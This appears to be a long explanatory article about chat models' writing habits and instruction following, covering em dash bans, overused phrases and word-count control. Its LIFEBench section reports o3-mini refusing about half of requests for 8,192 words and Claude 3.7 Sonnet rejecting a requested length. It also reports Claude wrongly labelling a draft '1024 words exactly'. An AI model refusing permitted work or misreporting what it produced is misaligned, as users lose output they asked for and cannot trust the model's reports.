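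Longer answers also seem to weaken the ban. When Freeburg asked for 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 14.03 em dashes per 1,000 words without a style instruction and 6.97 with the ban. The ban cut the rate by half, compared with two-thirds in the shorter essays. The instruction may have less effect as the text grows and separates it from the words being written. Each em dash may also make the next more likely, because a model continues in the style of the text before it. The long test used only three topics, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

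The ban also has to overcome the model's default style. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this pull with 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as "nails" for what a hammer drives in. Rana first calculated *P*₀, the probability that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, would give that answer with no ban. The prompt then forbade the word, and the model answered 16 times. The chance of a violation was roughly

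P(violation) = s(−2.95 + 2.76 × *P*₀),

where s is the same logistic function that LMArena uses. The formula gives 5% for a word that the model would almost never have chosen, 17% for one it would have chosen half the time, and 45% for one it would always have chosen. Individual prompts varied widely around this curve. Rana's task was also harsher than most style bans, because a question with one right answer leaves no good substitute, whereas a writer can usually replace an em dash with a comma or a full stop.

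A third explanation is that a ban puts the unwanted thing into the model's prompt, which may make the model more likely to produce it. OpenAI's ban on creatures in Codex, for example, names six of them. Psychologists call a similar effect in people ironic rebound, where someone told not to think of a white bear may find it harder to stop thinking of one. Researchers who study chat models often call it the pink elephant problem, after a similar example. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024), open models told to avoid a subject brought it up slightly more often than models given no such instruction.

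Rana's results suggest that naming the forbidden word causes some failures but isn't the main cause. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model failed, and in 13% of those where it succeeded. In most failures, the ban simply didn't lower the probability enough. Among words with a *P*₀ of at least 0.8, the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.90 when the model complied and only 0.19 when it failed. Part of that gap follows from the definition of failure, which requires the word to stay likely.

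*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported a more general rebound. The study gave nine open models prompts from a set of 5,000 that said "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely X was to come next. In most of the models, X was more likely soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text, though GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two largest, showed little or no rebound. This comparison doesn't show that the ban caused the rebound, because models tend to repeat words they have just read. A prompt that mentioned X without forbidding it would have been a better baseline.

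A model can also avoid a word while still processing the idea. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked only at answers in which Llama 3.1 8B left out a forbidden concept. They trained a simple classifier to detect the concept from the model's internal activity, and it detected the concept far more strongly than when the prompt had never mentioned it. However, the model's overall attention to the concept's name was slightly lower than when the prompt mentioned it without a ban. The ban left the concept active but did not make it more prominent. The full white bear effect would require both.

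The leftover activity can shape what larger models write. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven leading models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in the stories, but when it was "violin", one model described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". A second model, shown two stories and asked which one went with a given secret, was right up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A stricter instruction to avoid all associations made most models overcorrect. When the secret was "patience", one wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car.

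These models never broke the literal ban, so naming a word doesn't force a capable model to write it. The em dash is harder to avoid than a word few stories need, such as "violin", because models are more inclined to use em dashes by default and almost any paragraph has room for one.

### Saying what to do instead

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its current guide for Claude's users, advises them to say what to do, where possible, instead of what not to do. In place of "Do not use markdown in your response", it suggests asking for "smoothly flowing prose paragraphs". It also recommends giving a reason for an instruction, such as that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis. Anthropic doesn't strictly follow its own advice about avoiding bans, since a sample prompt in the same guide contains "DO NOT use ordered lists" and "NEVER output a series of overly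 short bullet points".

The advice makes sense because a ban on em dashes only rules out one option, while an instruction to use commas or separate sentences makes other options more likely. Holtzman and West found something similar when they gave the models a second word to focus on. With Llama 4, readers could no longer detect the secret word, but they could detect the substitute 71% of the time. The method worked less well with most of the other models, and not at all with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

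The most direct test of wording comes from programming. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added one rule to the instruction files of 86 coding tasks, requiring the comment "# @tracked" below the first line of every function that the model wrote or changed. Each task was run three times with each of four wordings of the rule. The table shows how often three of the models followed it throughout a task. A fourth, Qwen3-Coder-Next, almost never did.

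| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order ("Add the comment…") | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Direct order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Condition ("If you add or modify…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never… without the comment") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

Claude Sonnet 5 followed the direct order about four times as often as the prohibition. For Claude Opus 5, the more capable model, the difference was small enough to be chance. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, made no real difference to Opus 5 and lowered Sonnet 5's compliance by 22 percentage points. The experiment tested a single rule with one sentence per wording, so awkward phrasing could explain some of the gaps. "Never add a function without the comment" is also an odd prohibition because the model has to add something to obey it, whereas it can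 obey a ban on em dashes just by leaving them out.

In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) show that the effects of other features of a sentence, such as its length or word order, can easily be mistaken for an effect of negation. They asked nine models for answers of an exact length, wording the request in several equivalent ways. "Answer using exactly N words" succeeded 54.9% of the time, and "Avoid using any number of words other than N" only 33.8%. Results also varied among positive wordings: a longer sentence succeeded 48.2% of the time, and one that put the number at the end only 36.7%, almost as low as the "avoid" version. In a related test with eleven models, the double negative "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked as well as the plain instruction.

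Whether a rule matches a model's default behavior may matter more than how it is phrased. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that models followed more than 99% of coding rules that matched their defaults. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for rules that went against those defaults, regardless of how the rules were encoded. Positive rules also appeared easier to follow than negative ones.

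Anthropic's advice is therefore reasonable to try first, particularly with weaker models, but the evidence doesn't show that positive wording is generally better. None of these experiments compared a ban on em dashes with a request for other punctuation. Freeburg's markdown instruction removed nearly all headings, lists and bold type from twelve models' essays, but it combined a positive request for prose with a ban, so it's unclear which part caused the change.

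### Enforcing the ban with a program

Developers can also enforce the ban with a separate program instead of relying on the model to follow it. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks the text as a model writes it. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely, and has the model continue from there. It can enforce a list of 8,000 words and phrases, and with Google's open model Gemma 3 12B it removed all of them without making the writing worse. However, the repeated corrections reduced the model's output rate by 69% to 96%.

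A cruder method bans the first token of each phrase, which can ruin the writing. If "catatonic" begins with the token "cat", banning the word also bans every other word that begins with that token. With 8,000 phrases banned this way, a measure of writing quality fell to 28 out of 100.

The researchers also used the program's corrections as training data. They taught the model to prefer other tokens at the points where an overused phrase would have begun, which removed 83% to 92% of the phrases and changed writing quality by less than 1%. This training changes the model's default, so users don't have to ask, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which ChatGPT's users don't have. They could instead have a program replace every em dash in the finished answer, though a comma in the same place won't always make a good sentence.

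### Where the habits come from

Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version can show which stage of training produced a habit. In a 2025 study, Alex Reinhart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compiled 12,000 human texts from several genres. According to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, they gave models the first 500 words of each text and asked for the next 500, which could then be compared with what the human author had written.

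*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes a study that measured 66 features of grammar and vocabulary in the output of six models. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* quotes a GPT-4o sentence that begins "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The tuned models also produced 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "evaluation". GPT-4o overused some words far more, writing "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. Instruction-tuned models differed more from human writing than base models did, so much of this style must come from the later training.

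In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to identify which part of that training was responsible. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama model continue almost 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and it used all but one of those words more often than the human authors did.

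Juzek and Ward suspected that human feedback leads models to overuse certain words. To test this, they made 30 pairs of abstracts matched in topic and length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 people from the kinds of countries where AI companies often hire raters. In the roughly 4,000 choices left after the researchers excluded careless participants, people preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Under the formula for InstructGPT's reward model, that is a score difference of only about 0.1. But reward models can exaggerate mild preferences, as they did with lists, and reinforcement learning can exaggerate them further.

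The experiment makes human feedback a plausible cause but doesn't prove it. The two abstracts in each pair were separate texts, so people may have preferred one for reasons other than the words. The tuned Llama had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. Juzek and Ward thought this an unlikely source of the words, but they seem to have dismissed it too quickly, since models also copy habits from example answers. In their earlier paper, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they had warned that dividing responsibility among the possible causes isn't easy.

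Instruction tuning can increase or reduce a model's use of em dashes. In Freeburg's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the tuned version wrote none. GPT-4.1, which presumably learned from similar web text, wrote more than ten per 1,000 words, so the later training probably accounts for much of the difference between companies. Freeburg also reports that Altman once acknowledged adjusting how often ChatGPT used em dashes to suit users' preferences.

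It is less clear why the em dash in particular became a habit. Freeburg's theory is that models learn from markdown documents to mark divisions with dashes, and keep doing so in prose because an em dash is also normal punctuation. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has suggested instead that models learned the habit from digitised 19th-century books, which used more em dashes. Raters may also have thought that em dashes made an answer sound educated. Freeburg acknowledges that these explanations could all be true, and that the markdown theory is hard to test because both high and low rates of em dashes would fit it.

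### "Not X but Y"

Readers also often complain that chat models deny one description in order to offer a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The example comes from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), named after the classical term for a speaker's self-correction. The paper contains both measurements and proposals, and the measurements are more mixed than the complaints suggest.

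Boggia compared three Claude models with human writing in seven genres. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it less often than people (1.3 times compared with 8.2). The other five genres showed no significant difference. The samples were small, and Boggia notes that neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches also came from orators such as Lincoln and Jefferson, so they may be poor evidence of how people speak now.

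Errors in the counting could matter even more. Two people checked an Italian version of the detector by hand and found that 82% of the phrases it flagged in model-written text were genuine examples, compared with only 17% in human text. Most of the phrases flagged in human text were ordinary contrasts. If the English detector has the same flaw, it overstates how often people use the construction. Applying the Italian percentages to the English figures would turn the twofold difference in speeches into an elevenfold one and nearly remove the difference in informal answers. This is only a rough illustration, because the error rates probably vary with language and genre.

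Boggia also had the Claude models write 72 Italian texts, half of them with an added instruction to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. This made it 72% less common in speeches and 70% less common in argumentative essays, which brought it close to the human rate. In promotional texts it fell by 48%, which could be chance. The two larger models stopped using it, while the smallest only halved its use. The instruction gave examples of the phrases to avoid, so this is further evidence that naming a habit doesn't usually backfire in capable models.

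Under the proposals, developers would match the human rate for each genre rather than eliminate the construction, since a correction can be useful in an argument. Boggia recommends a small add-on to the model's parameters, trained on plain rewrites, that users could turn up or down. In a pilot with an open model, the add-on cut the average rate from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words. At three-quarters strength, it brought the rate in argumentative essays to 12.3, close to the human figure of 12, but at one-quarter strength it made the construction more common in promotional texts. Boggia measured only how often the construction appeared and checked the quality of the texts informally. The paper does not test the other proposals, such as changing the preferences used in training or adjusting the model's internal activity as it writes.

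Boggia blames the habit mainly on promotional web text and on raters who like confident phrasing, but calls this an inference from Juzek and Ward's work on single words. Boggia's paper did not compare models at different stages of training, which *Not X, but When* did for the Mandarin version of the construction.

### Old habits fade and new ones appear

OpenAI left its models' default use of em dashes unchanged in November 2025, but companies have since changed that default. The largest count comes from *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), by Graphite, a marketing firm that helps companies appear in search results and chatbots' answers. It compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 articles on the same topics by nine models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as the human writers did.

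But Astra used corrective phrases, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as people did. The firm found about 3,700 words, phrases and patterns that Astra overused, slightly more than in its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45% of the habits found in either model appeared in both. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The counts don't show that removing em dashes caused the corrective phrases, since many other things changed between versions.

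Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days after the study came out, and Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) added it to the comparison in an October update. The new model used em dashes 99% less often than Opus 5, and its word choice was closer to human writing overall. It still had 2,548 habits, only 4% fewer than Opus 5. It used "is genuinely" far less than Opus 5 did, but wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as people do and "rather than simply" 32 times as often.

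The em-dash figures are easy to check because they are simple counts and Graphite has published the articles. The number of habits is less meaningful because it depends on the firm's cutoff, which included anything a model used at least twice as often as people, above a minimum frequency. A phrase can also have a very high multiple because people hardly ever write it. All the human articles predate ChatGPT, which keeps machine-written text out of the human sample, but some differences may reflect changes in English since then. Models may also have different habits in articles than in chat replies. The firm's scores for "mannered prose" are even weaker evidence, because Claude Opus 5, one of the models being compared, assigned them.

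The corrective phrases also include much more than Boggia's construction. "Rather than" is often an ordinary way to compare two things, so the twelvefold figure doesn't mean that Astra makes twelve times as many empty corrections.

### Would readers tire of any style?

Models' habits change over time, which lends some support to the view that no particular mark or phrase is the problem. Em dashes are good punctuation, and the human essays in Freeburg's sample used between 0.33 and 17.12 per 1,000 words, so even GPT-4.1's rate was within the human range. Readers encounter a given author's mannerisms only occasionally, whereas ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by late 2025 and wrote for all of them in much the same default style. On this view, readers would tire of any style used that widely, and they will notice some other habit if a model gives up em dashes.

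Models repeat themselves more than people do, and researchers can measure this without asking whether readers are tired of it. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people used a larger vocabulary than models and varied their phrases much more. In its larger collections, the models wrote "one of the most" 2,787 times and people 870 times. Good writers also repeat themselves for emphasis, but the paper argues that the models' pattern of repetition differs from the human one. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) would count a model as failing to imitate human language if its texts differed from one another much less than human texts do, even if their average style were right.

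Both positions seem partly right. Scale makes any habit more noticeable, but a model with more varied phrasing would give readers fewer habits to notice. Removing the best-known phrases doesn't by itself make a model's phrasing more varied. After Paech and colleagues trained most of the overused phrases out of their models, vocabulary variety was 95% to 102% of its previous level.

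## Asking for an exact number of words

A word count is even easier to check than a ban on em dashes, but it can be harder for a chat model to meet. The model can obey the ban by avoiding one punctuation mark, but to hit 1,000 words it has to control the length of the whole answer. In the broadest test, *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models 10,800 requests each. Most came reasonably close to short targets but wrote far too little for long ones.

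### How LIFEBench scores an answer

The researchers started with 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese:

- 120 open-ended questions, such as how to use the programming tool Git effectively
- 120 pieces of creative writing, such as the continuation of a film script
- 80 reasoning problems, such as explaining unusual movements in a country's exchange rate
- 40 summaries of texts between 10,000 and 15,000 words long

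They combined each task with ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words, and with three conditions: the answer had to be "equal to", "at most" or "at least" the given length. For Chinese, they counted characters instead of words.

The basic measure is the length deviation, *d*:

*d* = (words written − words requested) / words requested

Averages of *d* can mislead, because an answer that is much too long cancels out one that is much too short. A few extreme answers can also dominate. Suri-I-ORPO, a model built for long texts, missed the 16-word target by an average of 2,142%, or about 340 words. The researchers therefore convert each deviation into a length score between 0 and 100. In the "equal to" setting,

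score = 100 × e^(5*d*) if the answer is too short, and

score = 100 × e^(−2*d*) if it is too long.

If a user asks for 1,000 words and the model writes 640, *d* is −0.36 and the score is 100 × e^(−1.8), or about 16.5. An answer of 1,360 words misses by the same amount but scores 48.7. In the other two settings, an answer on the permitted side of the limit gets full marks.

| Setting, with 1,000 words requested | Score for 640 words | Score for 1,360 words |
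|---|---|---|
| Equal to | 16.5 | 48.7 |
| At most | 100 | 48.7 |
| At least | 16.5 | 100 |

The researchers penalise short answers more than long ones because it is easier for a user to cut surplus text than to write what is missing. This is reasonable for an essay, but less so for an application form that rejects anything over the limit. In the results below, a score of 60 means an answer was about 10% too short or 26% too long.

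### From 16 words to 8,192

In the "equal to" setting, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on (61.3) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (60.0). The table gives scores at five of the ten lengths.

| Model | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
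| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | 52.6 | 35.6 | 58.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| LongWriter-GLM4-9B | 35.6 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 33.7 |

GPT-4o was fairly accurate for targets up to about 1,000 words but wrote little more than that when asked for longer answers. When the target was 8,192 words, its English answers were about 1,000 words long, or 88% too short, on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's English answers to requests for 1,024 words were about 50% too long. When asked for 8,192 words, 15 of the 26 models averaged no more than half the requested length.

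Scores were much higher for "at most", where 19 models averaged above 90. This is weak evidence that they can control length, because a model that always writes 500 words obeys every limit from 512 upwards. "At least" was easy up to 512 words and became difficult at about the same lengths as "equal to". Summaries were the hardest type of task for 19 models. In a separate test, longer source texts lowered the scores of 21 models but helped somewhat with the longest targets.

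Some requests were also odd. One asked a model to expand a short story to exactly 16 words, when the story was already longer. Another asked for an 8,192-word summary of a press briefing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that a summary should be concise and that 8,192 words was far too many. Such an answer scores close to zero, though many people would call it sensible.

Length control seems partly separate from general ability. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both ranked well above o3-mini on LMArena in May 2025, yet neither reached 50 on LIFEBench. LIFEBench's 26 models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do considerably better. Models were still unreliable at exact counts in 2026 tests by Zhan, Hu and colleagues, though these tests were stricter than LIFEBench and failed any answer that was even one word off.

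### Limits, refusals and early stops

When an answer falls short of 8,000 words, the model may be unable to write that much, it may have learned to stop early, or the software may have cut it off at the provider's maximum number of tokens per answer. That maximum was 8,192 tokens for several models in the study, including DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. English text needs roughly 1.3 tokens per word, so 8,192 words would take more than 10,000 tokens. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues apparently treated 8,192 tokens as equivalent to 8,192 words, and so they asked these models for English answers that couldn't fit within the limit.

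The limits explain only a small part of the shortfall, however. An answer that reached the maximum would still have contained about 6,300 words, 23% too few, but DeepSeek R1's English answers were 89% too short. GPT-4o's maximum of 16,384 tokens was enough for the whole text, but its answers were about as short as R1's.

Refusals account for more of the shortfall in some models. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues distinguish a direct refusal, in which the model declines and writes almost nothing, from a refusal with an attempt, in which it says the length is impossible but offers an outline or an opening. Both kinds were negligible up to 1,024 words and remained below 5% for most models at 4,096. At 8,192 words, o3-mini and o1-mini each refused in nearly half of cases, o3-mini usually outright and o1-mini usually with an attempt.

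o3-mini could write longer answers than these refusals suggested. Its maximum output was 100,000 tokens, and when the prompt asked for "at least" 8,192 words instead of exactly that many, its answers fell short by only 12% on average and its score rose from 16.7 to 76.2. In the "equal to" setting, its English answers averaged about 4,260 words when the prompt asked for 4,096, but only about 1,640, with the refusals included, when it asked for 8,192. GPT-4o scored below 2 in both settings.

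The refusal rates are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize". Any answer of more than 100 words that contained such a phrase counted as a refusal with an attempt. The method probably overstates that category for creative writing, since a character in a story can say these phrases. It should be more reliable for direct refusals, which are under 100 words.

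Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's safety training had accidentally taught its models to decline requests for very long answers. To see whether the problem began before that training, they gave four open base models a few examples and asked for 8,192 words. The base models did worse than their instruction-tuned versions, averaging between 567 and 1,090 words, and some of their answers also contained refusals. The researchers concluded that both early stopping and refusals come mainly from the first stage of training, on ordinary text, although they thought later training might make them worse.

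The conclusion is stronger for early stopping than for refusals. Few documents in the training text are probably 8,000-word answers to a question, so a base model is unlikely to continue an answer for that long. But by 2024 the web contained a lot of chatbot-written text, including apologies, and base models could have learned to refuse from it. The test also doesn't explain why o3-mini refused so much more often than other companies' models. That difference suggests that something in OpenAI's later training contributed.

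### Can a model tell how long its text is?

One common explanation for missed word counts is that models can't count their own words. A model writes tokens, which don't match words one to one, and nothing keeps a running total of words, so the model has to estimate the length from the text so far.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested whether three small open models could judge the length of their own summaries. They collected 1,000 summaries the models had written to targets between 100 and 400 tokens, then showed each one to the model that wrote it and asked how long it was. The errors grew steadily with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 8B was better at both estimating length and meeting a target when the unit was words rather than tokens.

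LIFEBench includes a similar test, in which each model had to add the true word count to the end of its answer. The reported counts tended to be closer to the requested length than the true counts were. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested number even when its answer was far from that length, so it was evidently copying the target instead of estimating. The models that reported their lengths most accurately, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to follow length instructions best. This correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a more capable model could be better at both.

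Reasoning models can count explicitly before they answer, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's published reasoning shows how much work this takes. For a 16-word story, it numbered the words of several drafts and got the length right, after 466 words of reasoning. For a 1,024-word story, it wrote 5,910 words of reasoning and added up the word counts of its sentences. It counted ten words in "It looked like the perfect day for the beach", which has nine, and finally labelled a 1,070-word draft "1024 words exactly". The story it gave as its answer had 1,088 words, only 6% too many, so the method worked fairly well, but it took more than five words of reasoning for each word of the story.

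Models also have some internal information about length that they don't state. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, recorded the activity inside Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and fitted a simple formula to predict the length of each answer from it. At the last token, the activity contained a good estimate of the length from the second layer onwards. At the first token, the deeper layers already contained information about how long the answer would be. The model therefore had at least a rough plan of the length, but the result doesn't show that it uses this information to decide when to stop.

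When Zhang, Du and colleagues trained four small models only to state the lengths of given texts, the models' scores for writing to a requested length barely changed. One score rose from 46.0 to 46.8 and another fell from 40.9 to 40.7. Models may miss length targets partly because they judge length poorly, but they also have to apply that judgment while writing.

### Planning an ending

A model stops writing when it produces a special end token. It could pick this token at any step, so to write 8,192 words it has to pick a different one thousands of times in a row. It also needs enough material, because it's hard to write another 7,000 words after saying everything in the first 900.

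Zhang, Zhou and colleagues examined how likely the stopping token was in four open models when only the length in the prompt changed. Up to about 2,048 words, requests for longer answers generally made the token less likely, so the models responded to the number. At the longest targets, this pattern often reversed. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the pattern was clearer in some models than in others.

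In a more practical test, the researchers did some of the planning for the models. They wrote outlines by hand, as tables of contents, and had four models use them to refine the prompt before writing. The target was 8,192 words.

| Model | Score without an outline | Score with an outline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.1 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.2 | 66.6 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 12.3 | 72.0 |

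The comparison is slightly unfair because the first column covers all four types of task and the second covers only creative writing, which was easier for most models. But the difference is far too large to come from the choice of tasks. GPT-4o mini could write about 8,000 words when it had a plan to follow, so its short answers were not due to a basic inability to write that much. People had supplied part of the plan, though, so the result doesn't show that the models could have made equally useful outlines themselves.

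A third explanation is that instruction tuning includes few very long answers. The two LongWriter models are a fairly direct test of this, because their developers trained them further to produce long texts. At 8,192 words they scored 22 and 32 points higher than the chat models they were compared with, but they did worse at short lengths. For 16-word answers, LongWriter-Llama3.1-8B scored 21.1 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 47.0. The extra training seems to have made the models write more in general, which helps only when the target is long. Reward models score longer answers higher, but that evidently isn't enough to have the same effect, perhaps because the answers people compare rarely run to thousands of words.

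### Training on length instructions

The simplest remedy is to put length limits into the training data. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues noted that public instruction-tuning datasets contained few such limits. They started with 3,200 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and added length limits that sometimes made the worse answer the better one.

Suppose that people preferred a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. The researchers made one copy of the prompt with a limit of 310 words, which both answers satisfy, so the longer answer still wins. They made a second copy with a limit between 100 and 300 words, which the longer answer breaks, so the shorter one wins. A model trained on both copies has to take account of the number in the prompt, because always preferring the longer answer or always preferring the shorter one would get one of the copies wrong.

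The researchers trained models on these pairs with DPO, the method Sheshadri and colleagues used to plant habits. They then tested the models on about 800 prompts that set a maximum length for the answer. The table shows how often answers went over the limit.

| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | DPO with length limits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 65.8% | 7.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% |
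| Llama 3 8B, base | 58.1% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% |

The best-known commercial models of the time often exceeded the limit, GPT-4 Turbo 49.3% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 37%. With limits cut to as little as a tenth of their original length, the trained Llama 2 base model still broke fewer than 10% of them, while the version with ordinary DPO broke almost all. The training had little effect on the quality of answers to prompts without a limit.

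This is convincing evidence that some of the failures came from missing training examples and not from anything fundamental about tokens. But the evidence covers only maximum lengths, mostly between 50 and 300 words. A model can obey "300 words or less" by stopping well short of the limit, which doesn't help when a user wants exactly 300.

### Counting for the model

Another remedy gives the model a counter without changing the model itself. Xiao and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that a tool can measure the length of its answer. At the end of each sentence, a program pauses the model, counts the text so far, inserts the total and lets the model continue. If the total is, say, 170 of 200 words, the model can begin to wrap up.

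The method worked well in most tests. The table shows the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were within 10 words of a target between 100 and 400 words, or had exactly the requested number of sentences.

| Task and target | Prompt alone | With running count |
|---|---|---|
| Report summary, words | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Biography, words | 8.6% | 73.7% |
| Report summary, sentences | 35.6% | 79.5% |
| Biography, sentences | 26.4% | 97.9% |

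A language model judging the answers rated their quality nearly the same as before. The smaller Qwen3-4B benefited less consistently. For targets in tokens, more of its answers came close to the target, but its average error rose slightly, so some answers must have missed by more than before. On general questions, models sometimes reached the requested length at the expense of the content. The researchers addressed this by fine-tuning the models on answers that included the counts, which also taught them to call the counter themselves.

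These results seem to conflict with Zhang, Du and colleagues' finding that training in counting barely helped, but the two methods differ. A running count is correct and reaches the model while it can still adjust its next sentence. Training a model to measure finished texts only improves its estimates, and doesn't teach it to act on them. Together, the experiments suggest that poor counting is an obstacle, but that correcting it helps only if the model uses the count as it writes.

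A chat model that can run code could use a similar method. It could finish a draft, count the words with a short program, and then revise. The program would replace the thousands of words Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while counting by hand, though Xiao and colleagues measured counts during writing, not revision of a finished draft.

### LARFT: practising both

LARFT, short for Length-Aware Reinforcement Fine-Tuning, combines practice in writing to length with practice in counting. The model first writes several answers to a prompt with a target length. A program rewards each answer according to how close it came:

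reward = 1 − |words written − words requested| / words requested, with a minimum of 0

The 640-word answer to a request for 1,000 words would get a reward of 0.64. A 1,360-word answer would get the same, because being 360 words over lowers this reward as much as being 360 words under. Reinforcement learning then shifts the model towards the answers that got higher rewards than the others for the same prompt.

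The same answers are also used to train the model to count words. Each exercise pairs the model's own text and a question about how many words it contains with the correct number. Answers that missed their target length are still useful for this. Counting has the most weight at the start of training, and its weight falls gradually to zero as the focus shifts to writing to length.

Zhang, Du and colleagues tested four small models on LIFEBench's targets below 4,000 words. The table gives the average deviation from the requested length, whether over or under.

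| Model | Before | Reinforcement learning on length only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% |

The deviation is a safer measure here than the length scores the researchers emphasise. Nearly all of those scores equal 100 × e^(−2*d*), where *d* is the average deviation, so they seem to penalise short answers as lightly as long ones. They are therefore not comparable with LIFEBench's own scores.

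Plain reinforcement learning on length produced much of the improvement, and the counting exercises added to it in all four models. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers of the right length made every model worse on this test. One likely reason is that the examples are all successes, so the model never learns what makes an answer miss the target.

With LARFT, Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.5% to 74.5%. Zhang, Du and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as negligible, which understates this drop. The other losses were mostly small, and LARFT preserved general instruction following better than plain reinforcement learning did in three of the four models.

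All four models are small, and the tests don't show whether the method would help a leading commercial model as much.

### Answers of 20,000 words

When asked for very long texts, models can also produce very different lengths from the same prompt. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models each request five times. One test asked for a story in 100 sections, totalling about 20,000 words. The variation in the table is the standard deviation of the five lengths as a share of their average.

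| Model | Average words written | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 445 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,198 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% |

Low variation isn't necessarily a good sign. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most consistent model because it stopped after two sections every time. LongWriter-8B wrote far more, but its standard deviation was almost 2,900 words, and its longer outputs were often repetitive. The study is from 2026, but its models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures describe an older generation.

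The models failed in two main ways. Some stopped early, often with a polite closing remark, and others jumped from an early section straight to the last one. He et al. suggest that models stop early when the answer grows so long that the instructions drop out of the text the model can process. That is hard to believe for answers of about 1,000 words, since these models can process many times that amount. The researchers' other evidence is more convincing. In two small Qwen models, attention to the instructions rose at the start of each new section, and this pattern broke down shortly before the writing went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation and that other causes may contribute.

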